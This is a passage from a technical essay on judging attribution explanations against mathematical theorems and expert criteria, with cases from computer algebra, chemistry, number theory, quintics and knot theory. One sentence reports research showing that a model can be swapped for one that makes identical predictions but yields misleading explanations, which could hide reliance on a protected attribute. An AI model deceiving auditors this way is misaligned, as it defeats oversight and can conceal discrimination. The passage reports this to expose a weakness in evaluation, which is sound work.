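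This reply is stronger for FIX than for T-FIX. In FIX, experts define the groups of features but not which groups should matter, so an attribution method can still give its highest score to an organ that no surgeon expected. In T-FIX, a claim that matches no criterion gets zero even if it is true and the model relied on it. A low T-FIX score can therefore identify an explanation that a specialist would find hard to check, but it can't show whether the reason given is spurious or a new discovery.

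## What agreement should change

Whether the reference is a theorem or an expert's criterion, a match with the attribution scores is evidence about the model. Bayes' rule, which updates the probability of a hypothesis when new evidence arrives, shows how strong that evidence is. Take the hypothesis that a classifier relies on the condition in a theorem, and suppose a researcher gives it a probability of 0.5 before computing any scores. If the hypothesis is true, the researcher expects the scores to match the theorem 80% of the time. A match could still fail to appear because the baseline contains the named symbol, or because a correlated symbol takes the credit. After a match, the probability of the hypothesis is

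(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × f),

where f is the false-match rate, the chance that the scores would match even if the hypothesis were false. The table also gives the results for a more sceptical researcher, who starts at 0.2.

| False-match rate | Probability after a match, starting from 0.5 | Probability after a match, starting from 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.40 |
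| 60% | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.20 |

At a false-match rate of 80%, a match is equally likely whether or not the classifier relies on the condition, so it shouldn't change our confidence that the classifier does. A match is hard to interpret without some estimate of this rate.

### What raises the false-match rate

One possible cause of agreement is that specialists find reasons for the scores only after seeing them. To measure how easily they do this, a researcher could show them the real ranking of symbols mixed with invented ones, without saying which is which, and ask them to explain the most negative symbol in each. If they found a convincing reason for 12 of 20 invented rankings, the false-match rate would be about 60%.

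Every additional symbol or classifier that a researcher inspects adds another chance of a match, as the calculation for Maple's 11 classifiers showed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues more generally that some false explanation is more likely to fit the data as the candidates become more numerous and more complex.

Some methods also highlight the same thing whatever the model has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates a related problem using BERT, a language model, with its weights replaced by random numbers. A simple classifier trained on this network's internal values could still predict better than chance whether a sentence from a film review was positive. A result well above chance can therefore be no stronger than what the same analysis would produce on a network that has learned nothing.

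Random weights give the false-match rate only for an untrained network. In the Risch case, a more realistic alternative is a trained classifier that relies on something other than abs. Researchers could create one by giving each formula that contains abs the label of a random formula of similar length without abs, then training on the altered data. Abs would no longer be a sign of failure in those data. If abs never had the most negative score in 20 such classifiers, the false-match rate would probably be below 14%.

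Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and accept evidence that fits what one already believes, can raise the false-match rate without anyone noticing. A researcher who expects a negative score for abs may accept the first result that agrees, but check the code and try another baseline after a result that disagrees. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of a false match, allowing up to three attempts raises the false-match rate to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The chance of a match when the hypothesis is true also rises, from 80% to 99%, but the probability that the hypothesis is true after a match still falls from 0.89 to 0.79. Fixing the method and baseline in advance avoids this. Otherwise, researchers should report every attempt.

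By this standard, the abs result is fairly weak evidence that the Risch classifier relies on the theory. The experts explained it afterwards, and nobody has measured how often they could have found a similar explanation anyway. The degree sum is a stronger case, because del Río and England had named it before the SHAP study. If meaningless scores would put it first between 1/18 and 1/9 of the time, its first place raises the probability that the study's classifier relies on it from 0.5 to between 0.88 and 0.94. Even this range is probably too high, since the degree sum might also score high if the classifier relied on a closely related feature.

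### When the theory shapes the labels

An algorithm's mathematical limits also affect the data that the classifier learns from. The labels that Barket and colleagues used record which methods succeeded in Maple, so if Risch tends to fail on absolute values for the reason in the theory, abs and failure occur together in the training data. A classifier can learn this correlation without learning the underlying condition that the parts of the formula must belong to a field. Its attribution scores for abs would be just as negative as if it had learned the condition.

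The earlier calculation used a single false-match rate, which obscured this possibility. Suppose the researcher still gives the condition a probability of 0.5, but splits the rest equally between a classifier that has learned only the correlation and one that has learned neither.

| What the classifier has learned | Probability before a match | Chance of a match | Probability after a match |
|---|---|---|---|
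| The condition | 0.50 | 80% | 0.64 |
| Only the correlation between abs and failure | 0.25 | 80% | 0.32 |
| Neither | 0.25 | 10% | 0.04 |

The match nearly rules out the possibility that the classifier learned neither the condition nor the correlation. But the classifier is still twice as likely to have learned the condition as the correlation, and further matches on similar formulas would not change that ratio.

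*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2025) criticises evaluations that compare explanations with an ideal answer, and proposes a method that doesn't need one. A follow-up, *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026), considers groups of models that perform about equally well. It shows that someone can replace a model with one that makes identical predictions but causes attribution methods to give false explanations, which the evaluation may then rate highly. This could hide a model's use of a protected attribute, such as race. A theorem about an algorithm is the same for every classifier, so comparing scores with it may not reveal how two accurate classifiers differ.

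For everyday use in Maple, it may not matter which of the two the classifier has learned, because a guard only has to predict whether Risch will succeed. If abs and failure are correlated in users' formulas as they are in the training data, the correlation is good enough.

The difference matters for formulas that contain the symbol but meet the condition. In |x² + 1|, the absolute value is redundant for real x, so only a classifier that had learned the correlation would treat it as an obstacle. Similarly, sin(1)·√x contains a sine, but sin(1) is a constant, so the formula is a radical algebraic function of x and Trager's theory does not exclude it. Conversely, √(x²) causes the same difficulty for Risch as |x|, but a classifier that had learned only to avoid abs would have no basis for predicting failure. Substitution tests on such formulas can distinguish the two kinds of classifier.

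Whether the model learned a rule or only a correlation also matters when someone wants to learn mathematics from it. Barket and colleagues planned to investigate whether their transformers learn the same rules as the integration methods. Attribution scores that match the theory can't show this, because a model relying on the correlation would produce them too. Someone who turned the correlation into a rule would reject every formula with abs, which is stricter than the theory requires.

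### Why the guard change does not depend on the scores

A match with an attribution explanation should not change anyone's confidence in a theorem, because the theorem has already been proved. Similarly, Maple's developers can add a check for abs without trusting the classifier or its scores, because the argument that no field can contain both x and |x| doesn't depend on them. The argument would be just as strong if the scores were meaningless and had drawn attention to abs by luck.

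The mathematics justifies a check that stops Risch from running on inputs outside its precondition. Whether the check would also save time depends on how Maple behaves. Barket and colleagues measured 0.125 seconds for the Field step on a batch of 1,024 formulas, or about 0.00012 seconds per formula. Searching a formula for one symbol should take about a millionth of a second, as the existing guards do, which is roughly a hundred times faster than Field.

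The check therefore saves at least the time for Field on each formula it correctly rejects, but a wrong rejection may send Maple to a slower method or one that gives a longer answer. Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how often Risch succeeds on formulas with abs. That can be counted from the published labels, so this decision doesn't require the attribution scores either.

### Results on held-out formulas and on Maple's test suite

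A model whose scores match a theorem may still fail on new kinds of input. Researchers usually compute the scores on held-out formulas from the same generators as the training data. When the same group trained models to choose among Maple's integration methods, it found that performance on such formulas can be misleading.

The selection models try to choose the method with the shortest answer, whereas a guard classifier predicts whether one method will succeed. The group did not report attribution scores for the selection models, so we cannot tell whether a match with theory would have predicted their performance. The results do show how much performance on held-out formulas can differ from performance elsewhere.

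In 2024, Barket and colleagues compared two kinds of neural network trained on 100,000 formulas. An LSTM reads a formula one symbol at a time. A TreeLSTM follows the formula's structure, so for sin(x²) it first combines x and 2 into x² and then applies the sine. They tested both on 25,000 held-out formulas and on 7,413 from a test suite that Maplesoft uses to check each release of Maple.

In a 2025 study, Barket and colleagues added transformers and tree transformers, which receive each symbol's position in the formula's structure. They trained the models on a million formulas and tested them on 70,000 held-out formulas and 13,040 from the test suite. The table shows how often some models from the two studies chose a method that gave the shortest answer.

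| Selector | Held-out formulas | Maple's test suite |
|---|---|---|
| Maple's fixed order (2024 test) | 60.5% | The standard for comparison |
| LSTM (2024) | 56.8% | Worse than Maple |
| TreeLSTM (2024) | 84.6% | Better than Maple by 55 formulas out of 7,413 |
| Tree transformer, two-stage (2025) | Almost 90% | 73% |

The TreeLSTM's lead over Maple shrank from 24 percentage points on held-out formulas to less than one on the test suite. When the researchers also counted answers within 5% or 10% of the shortest length, Maple did better.

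The 2025 study first used the same approach, with a separate classifier predicting whether each method is the best. All the models did well on held-out formulas, but only the TreeLSTM and the tree transformer beat Maple on the test suite, and only by a few problems. The two-stage design, in which a second model ranks the methods by answer length, did better. With it, the tree transformer chose a method whose answer was within 10% of the shortest length for 80.4% of the test suite, 17.3 percentage points more than Maple did. The tree versions again outperformed the sequence versions, modestly for transformers and by more for LSTMs. England concluded in July 2026 that the independent test suite had shown the "base gains weren't real", and that real learning needed the more sophisticated designs.

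Many of the remaining errors involved symbolic coefficients, which the researchers had replaced with the placeholder for large numbers. A classifier could treat every absolute value as the theory requires and still fail on ax², because the theory of absolute values doesn't cover the placeholder. To find out whether a match extends to users' formulas, researchers would need to compute both the scores and the accuracy on test-suite formulas that contain the named symbol.

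### How explanations affect understanding and reliance

People may trust an explanation because it agrees with what they know, but even a correct explanation doesn't guarantee that they understand the model. Baer and colleagues showed 200 people curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes by whether one short section had a peak or a valley. The rest of each curve had random peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed a heat map to know where to look. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups, in which 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted area covered the right section. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's decisions on 20 more without feedback.

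The table shows each group's average accuracy; guessing would give 50%. Cohen's d is the difference from the group with fully correct explanations, divided by the typical spread among participants.

| Correctness of the explanations | Average accuracy | Cohen's d | Participants who could name the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | −0.31 (inconclusive) | 17 of 51 |
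| 70% | 54.4% | −0.76 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | −0.87 | 2 of 48 |

Participants' accuracy fell significantly between 85% and 70% explanation correctness, but not between 70% and 55%. This suggests a threshold above 70%, below which the explanations were of little use. Even with fully correct explanations, only 23 of 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 decisions, and only 12 of those 23 could name the rule.

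Participants were often unaware of how little they had understood. When explanations were 70% and 55% correct, 40% and 37% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% when explanations were fully correct. This is a reason for caution when specialists find an explanation satisfying, as they did with abs, although the participants were not specialists and the task was deliberately abstract.

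The simulated AI always followed the true rule, so an explanation that was correct about the AI was also correct about the task. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when attribution scores match a theorem but misdescribe the classifier. Baer and colleagues suggest varying the correctness of the AI and of the explanation separately. The study also had no group without explanations, so it compares better explanations with worse ones but doesn't measure the benefit of having one.

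Other experiments, mostly using written explanations, have examined reliance, or how readily people follow an AI's advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measures appropriate reliance, which means following correct advice and overriding wrong advice. Adding explanations increased it by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without (40.0%), so the explanations did not help them recognise when the AI was wrong.

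Explanations can even make people follow more bad advice. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased reliance mostly when the AI was wrong, and the accuracy of people's decisions did not meaningfully change. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at cases where the AI's suggestion was wrong and differed from a participant's first answer. Participants with experience of AI switched to the wrong suggestion 32.3% of the time, and those without it 40.2%. The inexperienced group switched most often when shown text explanations (73.3%), and the experienced group when shown bar charts (59.0%).

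The effect of explanations depends on the task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes three studies. In one, seeing the AI's prediction made people more accurate, but adding an explanation increased only their confidence. In another setting, people given explanations agreed most with correct predictions and recovered best from wrong ones.

If scores that match a theorem have a similar effect, they may lead people to follow a classifier even when its predictions are wrong. This does little harm inside Maple, where an exact algorithm still has to produce the answer, but it could mislead a mathematician who uses the predictions directly. Researchers who publish matching scores should therefore also publish the classifier's accuracy on formulas that contain the named symbol, reported separately for formulas where the algorithm succeeds and formulas where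 it fails.

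## What disagreement can mean and how to find the cause

Attribution scores can contradict a theorem or an expert for at least six reasons. The table lists them, starting with the easiest to test for.

| Cause | Sign | Test that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken expert | The expectation rests on opinion or on a loose reading of a theorem. | Derive the expectation from the theorem, then look for labelled examples that contradict it. |
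| Theory that does not bear on the sampled inputs | The named feature is almost always present, almost always absent or unrelated to the label. | Count the labels with and without the named feature. |
| Equivalent formulation | The high-scoring feature seems to carry the same information as the named one. | Search for inputs on which the two features disagree. If there are none, try to prove that they are equivalent. |
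| Faulty attribution | The scores change a lot with the baseline, or hardly change when the weights are random. | Change the high-scoring feature. The prediction stays the same. |
| Shortcut in the data | The high-scoring feature goes with the label in the training data, but the theory gives it no role. | Change the high-scoring feature. The prediction changes, but the true label does not. |
| Incomplete theory | The high-scoring feature helps to predict the label even among inputs that the theory treats alike. | Change the high-scoring feature. The prediction and the true label both change. |

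The first three tests don't involve the model. For example, if a Trager classifier gave a sine a positive score, a researcher would first check that the sine applies to x, then count the training formulas that contain such a sine.

Equivalent formulations are easy to miss. One benchmark for graph neural networks attaches a "house", a square with a triangle on top, to random graphs and treats the whole house as the correct explanation. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that for several types of vertex, the square or the triangle alone predicts the label about as well as the whole house. A network can therefore be accurate without detecting the whole house, and *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) argues that it is then incorrect to grade its explanations against the house. Explanations of the same predictions also often differ between types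 of model, as *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found in 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets. It is therefore worth training a second type of classifier before revising a theory.

Sarpong and Commey point out that there is usually no answer to which of two attribution methods is correct, so comparing them is a poor way to find a faulty one. Changing the input is more informative, and one such experiment is enough for the last three rows of the table. The researcher changes the high-scoring feature, leaves the named feature alone, and works out the new true label.

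As in other interventions, the altered input should resemble the training data and contain no second feature that is sufficient by itself. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes the problem of a second sufficient feature for graphs with two motifs. If the prediction changes but the label does not, the cause may be a suppressor, which the model uses to correct another feature, rather than a shortcut.

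Each finding has different consequences for trust:

| Cause found | Trust in the explanation | Trust in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken expert | Unchanged | Unchanged, or higher if the model is right where the expert was wrong |
| Theory that does not bear on the inputs | Unchanged | Unchanged for similar inputs, but unknown where the theory applies |
| Equivalent formulation | The same as after a match | The same as after a match |
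| Faulty attribution | Lower, also for other results with the same method and settings | Unchanged |
| Shortcut | Higher | Lower, especially for new kinds of input |
| Incomplete theory | Higher | Higher |

Incomplete theory includes cases where the theorem is complete but someone missed some of the features that follow from it, as with the far-end edges of the type D quivers.

The list of causes isn't exhaustive. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced integrated gradients, describes a network for molecules in which several atoms had identical attribution scores despite having different neighbours. The scores were right because the network's design did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs, so it treated all atoms of the same type with the same kinds of bond alike.

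Without a reference, people often miss such faults. Adebayo (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, reports that participants failed to identify defective models from attributions and relied mainly on the models' predictions. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) reports that finding an unsuspected shortcut is harder than confirming a suspected one. With a theorem, a researcher knows in advance where the scores should fall and can notice a departure without already suspecting a particular shortcut.

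### Molecules with a known binding rule

Drug researchers train networks to predict whether a molecule will bind to a protein, but they rarely know the true reason for binding. In *Using attribution to decode binding mechanism in neural network models for chemistry* (2019), McCloskey, Taly and colleagues avoided this problem by defining the reason themselves. They wrote 16 rules, such as "fluoride and carbonyl", using ten small groups of atoms, and labelled real molecules from the Zinc12 database as binders if they satisfied the rule. For each rule, they chose 1,200 molecules for every combination of its groups being present or absent, so that the groups would not tend to occur together.

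They trained two types of graph network on each rule and scored the atoms with integrated gradients. The baseline was a blank molecule with all its features set to zero. An earlier version of the study, *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (2018), explains how they made this baseline neutral. Two-thirds of each training batch consisted of blanks, half of them labelled as binders, so the networks learned to give the blank a probability of 0.5.

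To compare the scores with the rule, they calculated an attribution AUC for each molecule, which is the probability that a random atom from the groups in the rule scores higher than a random atom from the rest of the molecule. For groups that must be absent, they reversed the scores. A perfect result is 1, and random scores give 0.5. The test AUC is the same measure for whole molecules, the probability that a binder ranks above a non-binder. The table shows four of the rules for one of the two types, a message-passing network.

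| Binding rule | Test AUC | AUC on altered molecules | Attribution AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naphthalene | 1.000 | 0.998 | 1.00 |
| Fluoride and carbonyl | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.61 |
| Primary amine, ether and phenyl | 0.990 | 0.915 | 0.60 |
| Unbranched alkane, primary amine and carbonyl, but no ether | 0.980 | 0.812 | 0.62 |

A low attribution AUC could mean that the scores were wrong or that the network had not learned the rule. To find out which, McCloskey and colleagues took molecules that a network classified correctly but whose high scores fell on the wrong atoms, and altered them at those atoms without breaking the rule. One molecule satisfied the rule "primary amine, ether and phenyl" and had a predicted binding probability of 0.97. The prediction fell to 0.20 after they changed some wrongly highlighted ring atoms and separated the amine from them with an extra carbon. In another molecule,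 changing one highlighted double bond to a single bond lowered the prediction from 0.97 to 0.018.

They found at least one such failure for every rule whose attribution AUC was not high. A network that had learned the rule would not have made these mistakes, so the model was at least partly at fault. The successful alterations were also evidence that the scores were faithful, since the scores had shown where to make them.

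A second test suggested that the data was a cause. The researchers added or removed up to two atoms or bonds in the held-out molecules in nearly every chemically valid way, which produced a set about 5,000 times larger. The networks usually did slightly worse on this set, and sometimes much worse. The original test molecules had come from the same database as the training molecules, Zinc12, so they had the same gaps. Some fragments in Zinc12 appear alongside the groups in a rule without being part of the rule, and a network that relies on those fragments can pass the original test.

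The evidence is less convincing for some rules. For the rule "fluoride and carbonyl", the message-passing network had an attribution AUC of only 0.61 but ranked the altered molecules almost perfectly. It must have learned something close to the rule, at least for molecules like these, so the attribution method may have caused part of the mismatch. McCloskey and colleagues found their failures by hand and did not report how many alterations had no effect.

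In a follow-up using some of the same data, *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks*, Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues (2020) tried 195 configurations for each combination of network, method and task. The best tenth all had predictive performance above 95%, but how well the attribution scores matched the rule still depended on the method and the type of network. The match also became worse late in training, even without overfitting. The researchers then planted a shortcut by labelling molecules by one chemical group and making a second group accompany it more and more often. As the networks came to rely on both groups, the scores from integrated gradients generally reflected the change, which supports using this method to detect shortcuts.

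McCloskey and colleagues then tested the hypothesis that a molecule binds to a real protein, ADRB2, if it has a benzene ring and a two-carbon chain leading to a charged nitrogen. They relabelled 15,224 molecules using this rule and trained a network on them. Its test AUC was 1.0, but its attribution AUC was only 0.11. The scores consistently highlighted only the nitrogen group. The rule covers nine atoms, with six in the ring, two in the chain and the nitrogen. If the nitrogen ranked above every atom outside the rule and the other eight ranked below those atoms, the attribution AUC would be 1/9, or 0.11. The network also gave a probability of 0.995 to an altered molecule that no longer satisfied the rule.

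The same procedure would work for computer algebra. A researcher could relabel Maple's formulas by whether they pass the Trager guard, train a classifier on those labels and check whether its scores single out the symbols that violate the guard. If they didn't, the researcher would have little reason to expect the scores of a classifier trained on Trager's actual successes to match the guard.

More recent models of binding have similar weaknesses. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, took 285 complexes and replaced the parts of each protein that touch the bound molecule with ones that should prevent binding. They then ran AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of the protein and the molecule together. In more than half of the cases it had originally predicted correctly, the molecule stayed in the same position.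 The expected result is based on physical reasoning, not measurements of the altered proteins, so a few expectations could be wrong, but the pattern is hard to explain if the model has learned the physics. *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction* tested for a shortcut by removing overlaps between training and test data and retraining leading models on the cleaned data. Their benchmark results dropped substantially.

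### An expectation about the wrong task

Sometimes the model and the theorem are both fine, and experts have misjudged which theorem matters. In *Studying number theory with deep learning*, Lowry-Duda (2025) trained small transformers to predict whether a whole number is squarefree, meaning that no square larger than 1 divides it. For example, 10 is squarefree, but 12 is not, because 4 divides it. The obvious method is to factor the number, and no known algorithm is much better.

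The transformers received only a number's remainders after division by each of the first 100 primes, which makes it hard to tell whether 4 or 9 divides it. The best transformer was right 70.6% of the time, compared with 60.8% for always answering "squarefree". Other mathematicians who discussed this with Lowry-Duda tended to think about how to compute the answer from the remainders. One idea was that the transformer partly reconstructed the number, but networks trained on related reconstruction tasks failed.

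If an attribution method had given most of the credit to the remainder for 2, an expert might have rejected that explanation because 10 and 12 are both even. Lowry-Duda trained new models on fewer inputs instead of using attribution scores. The remainders for the second hundred primes were useless, but those for 2 and 3 alone gave 70.1% accuracy.

Every even squarefree number is twice an odd squarefree number, so up to any large limit, there are about half as many even ones as odd ones. About 40.5% of even numbers and 81.1% of odd numbers are therefore squarefree, so answering "squarefree" for every odd number and "not squarefree" for every even number is right about 70.3% of the time.

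The mathematicians had been thinking about computing the answer, but the transformer only had to predict it. The difficulty of factoring limits computation but not this kind of prediction. The models did no better than chance at a harder question, whether a squarefree number has an even or odd number of prime factors. *On (not) learning the Möbius function* (2026) gives theoretical reasons to expect this difference.

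### Counting the real roots of quintics

Scores can also highlight the expected feature when the model uses it incorrectly. A quintic, or polynomial of degree five, has one, three or five real roots if none are repeated. No general formula gives the roots using only arithmetic and radicals, but exact methods can count the real ones. For example, *Real Univariate Quintics* (2019) derives conditions from Sturm sequences, which are lists of polynomials whose signs determine the number of real roots.

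In *On the Limits of Interpretable Machine Learning in Quintic Root Classification*, Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub (2026) asked whether machine learning could find such a rule by itself. They generated 40,000 quintics with coefficients between −10 and 10 and trained classifiers to predict the number of real roots. They also designed 63 features based on classical theory. The most important was Crit8, which they calculated by finding the critical points (where the derivative is zero), evaluating the quintic at each one from left to right, and counting the sign changes.

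The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for the three classes. Random guessing would give 33%.

| Input | Neural network | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients only | 84.3% | 59.9% |
| Coefficients and Crit8 | 89.9% | 84.2% |
| Coefficients and Sturm features | 85.2% | 62.1% |
| All 63 features | 87.0% | 68.2% |

To extract a readable rule, Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub trained a decision tree to imitate a network that had received all 63 features. The tree matched the network's answers on 98.9% of new quintics. In a SHAP analysis, Crit8 had 97.5% of the importance, 145.6 times as much as the next feature.

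The 97.5% figure, which looks like strong agreement with theory, does not apply to the network that received only coefficients. Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub suggest that this network may have learned something similar to Crit8, but the SHAP analysis can't show that. The tree had Crit8 only because people who knew the theory had supplied it. The researchers stress this, and conclude that none of their models discovered a readable rule for quintics from the coefficients.

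### Checking the extracted rule

The tree predicts one real root if Crit8 is 0, three if it is 1, and five if it is 2 or more. Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub consider these thresholds consistent with the theory, but the theory gives a different rule.

Between neighbouring critical points, a quintic only rises or only falls. It therefore crosses zero once if its signs at the two points differ, and not at all if they are the same. This also applies to the stretches before the first critical point and after the last. If the leading coefficient is positive, the quintic is negative far to the left and positive far to the right. The exact number of real roots is therefore the number of sign changes in the list

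−, p(c₁), …, p(cₖ), +

where c₁ to cₖ are the critical points and the outer signs are those at minus and plus infinity. Crit8 leaves out the two outer signs, which can matter, as this quintic shows:

p(x) = x(x − 1)(x + 2)((x − 3)² + 0.1)

1. The first three factors are zero at 0, 1 and −2. The last is at least 0.1 for every real x, so p has exactly three real roots.
2. Multiplying out gives x⁵ − 5x⁴ + 1.1x³ + 21.1x² − 18.2x.
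3. The derivative is 5x⁴ − 20x³ + 3.3x² + 42.2x − 18.2, which is zero at about −1.376, 0.455, 1.975 and 2.946.
4. At these points, p is about 39.3, −4.0, 8.8 and 2.9.
5. The signs are +, −, +, +, which change twice. Crit8 is therefore 2, and the rule predicts five real roots.
6. With the outer signs, the list is −, +, −, +, +, +. It has three sign changes, which is the correct number of roots.

The error isn't caused by the two coefficients that are larger than those in the training data. Replacing x with 2x and dividing the polynomial by 32 brings every coefficient into the training range without changing Crit8 or the number of real roots.

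The rule is wrong for every quintic with a Crit8 of 2. Two sign changes mean that the first and last critical values have the same sign. If both are positive, the sign at minus infinity adds one change and the sign at plus infinity adds none. If both are negative, only the sign at plus infinity adds a change. Either way, there are three sign changes and so three real roots. A quintic with five real roots has four critical values with alternating signs, so its Crit8 is 3. The threshold between three and five roots should therefore be 2.5 instead of 1.5.

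Moving the threshold would not fix the rule completely, because a Crit8 of 1 is ambiguous. The quintic x((x − 2)² + 0.1)((x + 2)² + 0.1) has critical values of about −3.1, −10.1, 10.1 and 3.1. Its Crit8 is 1, but its only real root is 0.

| Crit8 | True number of real roots | Extracted rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 or 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |

The right feature can get a high importance score even when the model has learned the wrong function from it. Feature importance measures how much the output depends on Crit8, and it could be just as high with the threshold in the wrong place. To check the function, a researcher has to compare the model's prediction for each value of Crit8 with the theory.

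It is unclear why the tree's threshold is 1.5. If the labels and features were correct, a threshold of 2.5 would separate all the quintics with five roots from the rest. The error may come from the network that the tree imitated, the code for Crit8, or the rule as published.

A similar question is why adding the Sturm features raised the tree's balanced accuracy by only 2.2 percentage points, which Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub do not explain. The features include the number of sign changes in the Sturm sequence at minus infinity and at plus infinity. By Sturm's theorem, the first minus the second is exactly the number of real roots. For a typical quintic, the two numbers add up to five, so a tree could find the number of real roots from either one with just two thresholds.

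The easiest next test would be to calculate the Sturm count for all 40,000 quintics and compare it with the labels. Frequent differences would point to an error in the features or the labels. If there were almost no differences, the tree's training would be the more likely cause. Checking the accuracy for each class would also help, because a tree that favoured the common classes and never predicted five roots could score at most 66.7%.

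Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub also tested their models on out-of-distribution polynomials, with coefficients up to ten times larger than in training. For degrees two to four, decision trees that received exact algebraic features still had a balanced accuracy of 100%. Networks that received only coefficients did worse, and for degree four their accuracy fell from 95.4% to 83.1%. The trees needed only 50 to 100 examples to become almost perfect, while the networks needed thousands. The researchers conclude that the networks learned approximations that depend on the training range, rather than learning the exact rules.

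This is good evidence about the networks for degrees two to four, but the text gives no such figures for quintics. Even stable results for quintics would not show that the Crit8 rule was correct. Multiplying a quintic by ten changes neither its roots nor its Crit8, so where the rule is wrong, it gives the same wrong answer before and after scaling.

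## When no theorem exists yet: proof after the attribution

For quintics, the theory existed before the classifiers, so researchers could check the extracted rule against it. When no theorem exists, they can start with attribution and look for a proof afterwards. They train a network to predict one property of a mathematical object from others and use attribution scores to find the inputs that matter. Mathematicians then state a relation between those inputs and the output, look for counterexamples and try to prove it. Aliniaeifard and Li drew their conjectures about e-positivity from an attribution ranking, and the quiver researchers went on to prove a characterisation of affine type D.

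As with Maple's check for abs, the proof then stands without the scores, but it doesn't show that they described the network correctly.

### From a dozen knot invariants to a theorem

The best-known example comes from a 2021 *Nature* paper by Davies and colleagues. A knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians describe knots by invariants, which are properties that stay the same however someone bends or stretches the loop without cutting it. Some invariants are algebraic, such as the signature, which is a whole number. Others are geometric and describe the shape of the space around the knot. The researchers looked for a connection between the two kinds.

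Davis (2021), in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, breaks the project into eleven steps. The mathematicians chose about 12 geometric invariants, then calculated these and the signature for 2.7 million knots. A network with three hidden layers of 300 units learned to predict the signature from the invariants with 78% accuracy. Chance would have given about 25%, so the signature and the invariants had to be related.

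They then scored the inputs. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, gives the formula for the score of invariant i:

rᵢ = (1/N) Σ |∂L/∂xᵢ|

The sum runs over the N training knots, and L is the loss, which measures how wrong a prediction is. The gradient saliency described earlier uses the gradient of the output instead. The difference matters because the loss is almost flat where the network is confident and right, so those knots add little to the score, and the ranking mostly reflects knots on which the network was wrong or unsure.

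Three inputs stood out: the longitudinal translation λ, and the real and imaginary parts of the meridional translation μ. Both translations describe the geometry close to the knot, λ for a path along the strand and μ for a path around it. The mathematicians combined them into a new quantity, the slope:

slope(K) = Re(λ/μ) = λa/(a² + b²), where μ = a + bi and λ is real.

For example, λ = 10 and μ = 2 + i give a slope of 10 × 2/5 = 4. In a plot, the signature was roughly half the slope, so a knot with these values should have a signature of about 2. The slope alone predicted the signature with 78% accuracy, matching the accuracy of all the original inputs together.

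The first conjecture was that the signature σ never strays far from half the slope, relative to the volume of the space around the knot:

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ vol(K) + c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. The mathematicians suspected that one class of knots might violate this, generated about 36,000 of them and found counterexamples. They then proved a weaker inequality, which holds for every hyperbolic knot K with a single constant c:

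|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K)/inj(K)³

inj(K) is the injectivity radius, which roughly measures how narrow the space around the knot becomes. If this radius is 0.1, dividing by its cube multiplies the bound by 1,000, so the theorem allows a much larger gap for such knots.

The volume and the injectivity radius appear in the theorem but were not among the three inputs that the scores singled out. The theorem is still consistent with the scores. These two quantities only limit the error, so the theorem doesn't imply that a network needs them to predict a typical signature.

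### What remains unknown about the knot network

Counting the theorem as a successful test of the scores would be circular, because the mathematicians built the slope from the highest-scoring inputs. Still, the scores identified useful inputs better than chance would have. There are 220 ways to choose three inputs from 12, and the three with the highest scores contained almost all the useful information about the signature.

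That is stronger evidence about knots than about how the network combines the three numbers, because another function of λ, a and b could also be right 78% of the time, but on different knots. To test whether the network computes the slope, a researcher could find pairs of knots with almost the same slope but very different λ and μ, and check whether the network's predictions agree. Doubling λ and μ together would leave the slope unchanged, but the new numbers might not belong to any knot.

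Liu and colleagues made a second attribution on the same data in *KAN: Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (2024). These networks learn a curve for each connection instead of a single weight, so people can plot how the output depends on each input. Theirs reached 81.6% accuracy with about 200 parameters, versus roughly 200,000 in the original network by Davis's count, and the meridional translation again ranked among the most important inputs. The result makes it less likely that the first ranking was a quirk of one architecture. But both networks learned from the same knots, and Liu and colleagues already knew the theorem, so this was a check against a known answer rather than an independent discovery.

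### Would ordinary statistics have been enough?

Davis thinks the network's role in the knot result was small. It showed that a relation existed and narrowed the inputs to three, while people did the rest with their own ideas, specialised knot software and a linear regression. He argues that conventional statistics or a support vector machine would have been more suitable, since the problem had only a dozen inputs, a simple relation and millions of examples. Liu and colleagues' much smaller network supports his point about model size.

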